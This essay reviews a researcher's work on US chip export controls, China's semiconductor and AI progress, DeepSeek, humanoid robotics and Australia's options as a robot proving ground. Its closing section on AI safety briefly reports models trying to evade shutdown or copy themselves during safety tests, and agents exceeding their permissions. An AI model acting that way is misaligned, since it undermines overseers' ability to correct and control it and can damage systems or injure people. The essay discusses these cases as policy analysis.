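Zhang's most important claim about export controls is that they give Chinese firms a chance to catch up. Her explanation, set out most fully in the June 2023 article, starts from the failure of earlier subsidies. Chinese phone and computer makers preferred imported chips, and Chinese chip factories preferred imported machines, because the imports were cheaper and better. Domestic toolmakers therefore had government money but few customers, and without customers they could not find out what was wrong with their machines.

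Export controls cut chip factories off from better foreign tools, so they had to buy from Chinese toolmakers, report faults and wait for improvements. The controls also gave electronics companies a reason to invest in their suppliers. Zhang added that the timing helped China, because ten years earlier Chinese firms would have known too little to benefit.

The explanation is persuasive because it shows why a ban might achieve what billions of dollars did not. It also fits her earlier work on network effects in mobile payments.

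China wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before the export controls. The Big Fund and the de-IOE campaign both date from 2014, and in 2015 the government aimed to meet 40% of the country's chip needs at home by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Yang (2025) argues that because China will pursue self-reliance anyway, the United States should ban chip exports entirely. That China started earlier does not contradict Zhang's claim that the controls sped up the effort, and its slow progress under the earlier targets supports her claim.

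Events since December 2025 offer a better test of whether American restrictions were driving the effort, because lifting some of them should then have slowed it. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but the Chinese government told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to operations overseas, while the American rules required the chips to stay inside China. By April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales there, according to the newsletter AI Central. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) reports a speech that month in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China needed independent innovation "to withstand any containment or suppression".

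A critic of Zhang could say that the drive does not depend on American restrictions. She could reply that Beijing learned from the restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and that one approval did not change this. Ding's reference to containment supports her, although officials also use foreign pressure to justify policies they already favour. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) similarly concludes that China accelerated longstanding efforts after 2019 and would not stop because the H200 was available.

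The episode also shows that Zhang's explanation is conditional, because controls help domestic suppliers only while customers can't go back to the foreign product. She recognised this with gallium, where she expected Western buyers to return to China as soon as it relaxed its rules. Chinese chip buyers might well have done the same in 2026, since Tencent had signalled that it would buy H200s. The Chinese government discouraged such purchases, and so now maintains the protected market that American controls may have created.

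### How far behind Chinese chipmakers remain

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the State Department and at the National Security Council, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025 that China was not catching up. He compared the two sides by total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, which he considered the measure that mattered. Huawei's best AI chip roughly matched, on paper, an Nvidia chip released three years earlier. Huawei planned no better chip until the end of 2027, when he expected Nvidia's newest product to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

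Nvidia's larger output widened the gap. McGuire used a press estimate that Huawei would make 600,000 AI chips in 2026, double its 2025 output, compared with about 5 million from Nvidia in 2025. He thought each Nvidia chip was five or six times as good as Huawei's in 2025 and might be ten times as good in 2026. On those figures, Nvidia produced roughly 90 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2025. If Nvidia's output then grew by 25%, as he assumed, the ratio would rise to about 100 in 2026, even with Huawei doubling its production.

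These are rough forecasts from a former official defending a policy he had worked on, and he acknowledged real doubt about Huawei's output. But the estimates would have to be off by a very large factor for the two companies to be level. He also pointed to direct evidence that the controls had done damage. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, which was made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the new one was substantially worse by the standards of its time.

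China's position in 2026 looks much better when measured by its dependence on imports. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic companies would supply 50% of China's AI chip market that year, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. SMIC planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips and was testing a 5-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), according to AI Central. It was using an older kind of lithography that the American controls were supposed to make inadequate. Huawei's newest AI chip was also helping to run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

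Market share can be misleading, however. Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 AI chips a year, 20 of them domestic. If a ban cuts imports from 80 to 20 and domestic production stays the same, the domestic share rises to 50%, but customers get 60% fewer chips. Chinese production has actually grown, so the example exaggerates, but it shows how Zhang and McGuire can both be right. China can become less dependent on American chips while its total computing power falls further behind.

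The evidence for her explanation is strongest in equipment and older chips. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers of older chips are switching to local suppliers partly to protect themselves against future controls, but also because of government pressure and improved local products. At a Shenzhen trade fair in late 2025, crowds gathered around the stand of SiCarrier, a state-backed maker of chipmaking tools, according to Michigan Public's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip* (2025). The crowds are weak evidence of quality, but these are the products for which Zhang said Chinese firms had lacked customers.

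Her own forecasts have a mixed record so far. In June 2023 she wrote that SMIC was a considerable distance from mass-producing even 14-nanometre chips. She had underestimated SMIC, since by 2025 McGuire was citing Chinese output of more than 50 million smartphone chips a year, which he counted among the demands on 7-nanometre capacity. In July 2023 she suggested that China might close its gap in chipmaking technology within five to eight years, or between 2028 and 2031. This looks optimistic for AI chips if McGuire is even roughly right, and more plausible for the older chips used in cars and appliances.

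### What she asks of Washington and Beijing

Zhang wants concessions from both governments. In the "Silicon Curtain" article, she asked Washington to intervene less, reconsider protectionist trade policies and treat China as a collaborator rather than a competitor. This goes further than the article she wrote with Dodgson and Gann five months earlier, which accepted defensive policies for chips and AI. She did not explain how Washington should combine those defensive policies with collaboration.

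She asked Beijing to lower its trade and regulatory barriers, govern more transparently and protect intellectual property better. In 2023 she had also warned that self-sufficiency "often runs the risk of leading to self-isolation". The H200 episode makes her advice to Beijing more urgent, because Washington can no longer reopen the trade in AI chips unless Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them. Chinese chipmakers that have gained customers under the controls now have a strong reason to oppose such purchases.

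## Writing on Chinese AI and robotics, 2025 and 2026

Zhang's articles on AI follow from her work on chips, since a main purpose of American controls on chip exports is to slow Chinese AI. Most of the articles are short pieces for general readers, and none presents new data. Her University of Technology Sydney profile does not list AI among the industries she researches.

### The DeepSeek article

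On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and reportedly cost much less to develop. Nine days later, Zhang wrote about it in The Conversation with Wanning Sun, a professor of media and communication and UTS:ACRI's deputy director (Sun and Zhang, 2025).

Sun and Zhang thought R1 undermined the common Western beliefs that Chinese companies only imitate and that American controls would keep Chinese AI well behind. They thought Western observers had overlooked a new generation of Chinese entrepreneurs who put basic research ahead of quick profits. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, never studied outside China, and Sun and Zhang wrote that nobody on his research team had either. They therefore questioned American legislation to keep Chinese graduate students out of US universities. Less than three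 years earlier, Zhang, Gann and Dodgson had written that China lacked top talent in AI. DeepSeek is a strong counterexample, though it can't show on its own that the shortage was over.

The article's message for Beijing was that "excessive control kills innovation". The Chinese government had restricted its technology companies until mid-2023 and loosened its controls after ChatGPT appeared. This view fits the 2021 book's preference for markets over planning, but one success soon after a policy change is weak evidence that the change caused it.

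Sun and Zhang were less sure about censorship. DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and they asked whether a Chinese AI tool with such limits could be truly competitive. They reported the Australian government's caution about data security but gave no view of their own. The government banned DeepSeek from its devices in February, according to The Strategist's *As China's AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* (2025).

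Both problems are worst in DeepSeek's own app. People can also download R1, run it on their own computers and modify it. A hospital that runs its own copy sends no patient records to China, and a developer can retrain the model to answer questions that the app refuses. After R1, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies adopted the same strategy of offering models for download, according to Choo, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday. Censorship has probably deterred developers less than Sun and Zhang feared.

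They recommended that Australia invest in AI research infrastructure, train more of its own specialists, and choose scientific partners mainly for research excellence rather than geopolitics. They warned that "growing paranoia" about working with Chinese researchers could make the country miss the next breakthrough.

### The case for tighter controls and closer allies

Others drew opposite lessons within a day. In *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the controls had barely started to work. They took full effect only in October 2023, and DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that China could import until then. A new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, so the think tank expected the American advantage to grow as Chinese stockpiles aged.

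It also argued that better methods do not make chips less important, just as oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol. It cited Liang's complaint that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. It called on Washington to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent banned chips through data centres abroad.

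The second disagreement was about Australia. The Strategist's *DeepSeek's disruption* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, called for less dependence on Chinese technology. Like Sun and Zhang, it recommended that Australia invest in its own AI. But it recommended partners from AUKUS, the security pact with Britain and the United States, and from other friendly countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

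The two sides differ most over a project that is both excellent and risky, such as joint work with a Chinese laboratory on making models cheaper to run. The Strategist's position would presumably rule it out. Sun and Zhang's rule favours it, but Zhang had accepted in 2024 that AI needs "more defensive policies" because of its military uses. Sun and Zhang don't explain in their article how to weigh excellence against risk.

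### Training costs and access to chips

Sun and Zhang wrote that R1's cost was reportedly a fraction of GPT-4o's, but gave no figure. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, gives a total of about 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, or about US$5.6 million at an assumed rent of US$2 an hour. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that produced R1 at US$294,000.

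The V3 total excludes earlier research and experiments, and it is based on a rental price rather than what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The papers are good evidence that the final training was efficient, but they don't show that a company with US$6 million could have made R1. The excluded experiments also required chips, which the controls were meant to make scarce.

Scarcity probably encouraged efficiency. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the controls pushed DeepSeek to use memory better and to train on synthetic data. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts part of this but doubts that it helps China in the long run. A laboratory that learns to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power can match a rival that has ten times as many chips, but only until the rival copies the method. DeepSeek published its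 methods, so American companies could copy them.

By December 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, some months behind the strongest American models. Amazon released a downloadable model that month as an American alternative, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Sun and Zhang were right that R1 was not a fluke. The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted a large and growing American lead, but it had not appeared in the models.

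But the loophole stayed open for most of that time, until the United States started requiring licences on November 19, 2026, for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

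If the estimate is right, Moonshot still depends heavily on American chips, and Chinese progress since R1 is weak evidence that the controls don't matter. Chinese buyers' behaviour suggests the same. *China Has Banned NVIDIA. Did Anybody Notice?* (Jander, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba in September 2025 to stop testing Nvidia chips. Yet Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* (2025) found, from more than 100 tenders and academic papers, that buyers in China were getting Nvidia's H200 chips on the grey market.

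Zhang's position became more balanced. In a May 2026 commentary for UTS:ACRI, Zhang (2026) called the results of the controls "mixed" because they had raised Chinese companies' costs and limited their access to the best hardware, but had also accelerated Chinese alternatives. Her example was DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, which reportedly works closely with chips from Huawei and Cambricon. She expected two rival AI ecosystems, an American one built on Nvidia chips and closed models, and a Chinese one built on open models, low costs and industrial use. She thought countries such as Australia might have to work with both. She still thought complete separation was unlikely because each side depends on the other's supplies.

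The same article covers China's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese origins that had moved to Singapore. Manus makes agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Zhang read the decision as a warning that founders could no longer freely combine Chinese talent with American capital. She did not repeat her 2025 warning about excessive control, although it seems to apply. Selling a start-up is one of the main ways its founders and investors make money, so fewer people may start AI companies in China if Beijing can veto the sale even after the company has moved abroad.

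### From chatbots to robots

In 2026 Zhang turned to robots. China's televised new year gala in February showed humanoid robots performing martial arts close to children. Zhang (2026), in The Conversation, called the show "a prime-time industrial signal". About two weeks later, in The Diplomat, Zhang (2026) contrasted "AI in the cloud", where the United States leads, with "AI in steel", meaning AI in machines that sense and move. She argued that China was trying to shift the contest to AI in steel.

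She bases her case on how China makes things. Local governments fund sites where robots practise tasks and generate training data. Makers of motors and power electronics for electric cars can also supply robot makers. In March 2026 the government released its first national standards for humanoid robots, which make it easier to combine parts from different companies. Each version of a robot then helps engineers make the next one cheaper and more reliable.

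Zhang also identified weaknesses in China's robotics industry. Chinese companies sell harmonic reducers, the compact gears in robot joints, for 30% to 50% less than Japanese ones, but need Japanese and European machine tools to make them precisely enough. They also rely on Nvidia's robotics software. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, saw a similar division of labour at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2026, where more than half the humanoid exhibitors were Chinese, while Nvidia presented the AI models and simulators.

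Her comparison with electric cars is weaker, because drivers already wanted cars and Chinese companies had to offer better or cheaper ones, whereas few customers yet have a use for a humanoid robot. In June 2026 the China specialist Samm Sacks told Fortune (2026) that most humanoids were still performative rather than functional, and the investor Chibo Tang said that weak demand was keeping companies from mass production. More than 150 Chinese companies had entered the business by November 2025, when China's planning agency warned of a flood of robots, according to CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robots Labeled Next Big Bubble For Chinese Companies* (2025).

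Zhang's 2021 book describes a burst of experiments, after which customers choose among the results. The many competitors in humanoid robotics look like such a burst, but humanoids have few customers, so investors and officials are doing much of the choosing.

### Unitree and "Physical AI"

Zhang discussed the share offering of Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, in *Physical AI is next*, which the Lowy Institute published in August 2026. The offering shows how much investors were willing to pay before demand appeared. "Physical AI" means AI that controls machines in the real world through sensors and motors. Zhang had called it "embodied intelligence" in earlier articles, and companies use several other names, according to CSET.

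Unitree's share offering valued the company at about US$9 billion and raised around US$900 million. That valuation was 219 times its 2025 earnings, which implies a profit of about US$41 million. At the same share price, Unitree would need to earn nearly nine times as much to bring the ratio down to 25. Small investors applied for more than 8,000 times as many shares as were on offer to them. Zhang concluded that buyers were paying mainly for the chance that Physical AI becomes the next great computing platform.

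She found DeepSeek's US$20.8 million investment in Unitree as interesting as the valuation, because it links a maker of AI "brains" with a maker of affordable "bodies". But the stake is only about 0.2% of Unitree, so it gives DeepSeek little control. It shows an intention to cooperate but does not prove that DeepSeek's models can run a robot.

Zhang Yaqin, a professor of AI at Tsinghua University, said in June 2026 that a breakthrough in physical AI comparable to ChatGPT was about five years away and that driverless vehicles would be the first commercial use (Ge, 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*).

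### Australia as a proving ground

Zhang proposes that Australia become a place where robots "learn how to work in the real world" rather than compete with China and the United States to make humanoids. The government would build test sites, set safety standards for robots, decide who is liable for accidents and allow supervised trials. Australian companies could then sell testing and certification abroad. In February she had suggested that Australia concentrate on specialised robots for mining, farming, aged care and remote work. The Australian Government's *National Robotics Strategy* (2024) is more ambitious about production, with the goal of making more of the country's robots domestically.

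Her best precedent is mining, where Australia became a leading user of self-driving trucks without leading their manufacture. In May 2023 Australia had 975 of the nearly 1,600 self-driving haul trucks in the world's surface mines, according to S&P Global (2023). AEI, an American think tank, recounts that the mining company Rio Tinto began trials in 2008 and later ran American-built trucks from a control centre in Perth.

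But a mine is an easier place for a robot to work than a nursing home. The mining company controls the roads and can keep people away from the trucks, while a care robot must work within reach of frail patients. Success in mining is therefore better evidence for starting in remote industries than for her whole list. It would also fit the prediction in *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo, 2026) that Physical AI will spread task by task.

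Australia would also need to keep some of the data from robot trials. According to another Lowy Institute article, foreign-owned data centres could leave Australia supplying land, electricity and water while others keep the technology. Serving as a proving ground carries the same risk, because a foreign maker could test its robots in an Australian hospital, take all the data home and use it to improve its product, leaving Australia with only the trial. Contracts would have to give the hospital, local researchers or the regulator a share of the data, and makers could object or go elsewhere.

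Singapore is an obvious alternative. It is preparing a test bed in the Punggol Digital District, and JTC, the government agency that develops the site, has named Unitree as one of the partners. Punggol covers 50 hectares, and planners expect it to support about 28,000 jobs and 12,000 students, according to eWeek's *Singapore's Physical AI Push*. Australia can't easily match that concentration of people and buildings, but Singapore has no large mines or cattle stations. This strengthens the case for Australia to specialise in remote work.

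Parts of Zhang's advice are also in tension. Her February article recommended security checks on suppliers before robots enter hospitals, ports or aged care. Many affordable robots are Chinese, so strict checks could exclude the machines that are most important to test at an Australian proving ground. Her Diplomat article partly addresses this by recommending restrictions on high-risk uses alongside cooperation on basic safety, incident reporting and low-risk industrial equipment. Under this approach, Australia might accept a company's farm robot but reject its hospital robot.

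### Her views on AI safety

Zhang's fullest statement on AI safety comes at the end of the August article. She mentions models that tried to evade shutdown or copy themselves during safety tests. She thinks "human hubris" may be a more accurate explanation than the common description of AI "going rogue". In her view, the deeper problem is that AI's abilities can advance faster than the institutions that keep it safe. A software agent that exceeds its permissions can damage computer systems, and a robot that does so can injure someone.

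She concludes that safety is a capability companies need before they can deploy autonomous machines, and not simply a brake on innovation. This makes commercial sense for robots, because a hospital will not buy one it can't insure. It works less well for harms to third parties, which neither the maker nor the buyer has enough reason to pay to prevent. Her proposed liability rules would help with accidents that investigators can trace to a particular machine.

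Such rules need capable regulators, and it is unclear whether Australia has them. The government scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026), and its National AI Plan stresses data centres, telecommunications and training. Zhang argues that Australia can build on its experience of regulating mines, aviation and health care. That experience covers physical hazards well, but regulators would also have to assess software, and a certificate for one version may not be valid after an update. Her proposals mainly concern robots, and she has written little about how governments should regulate frontier models.
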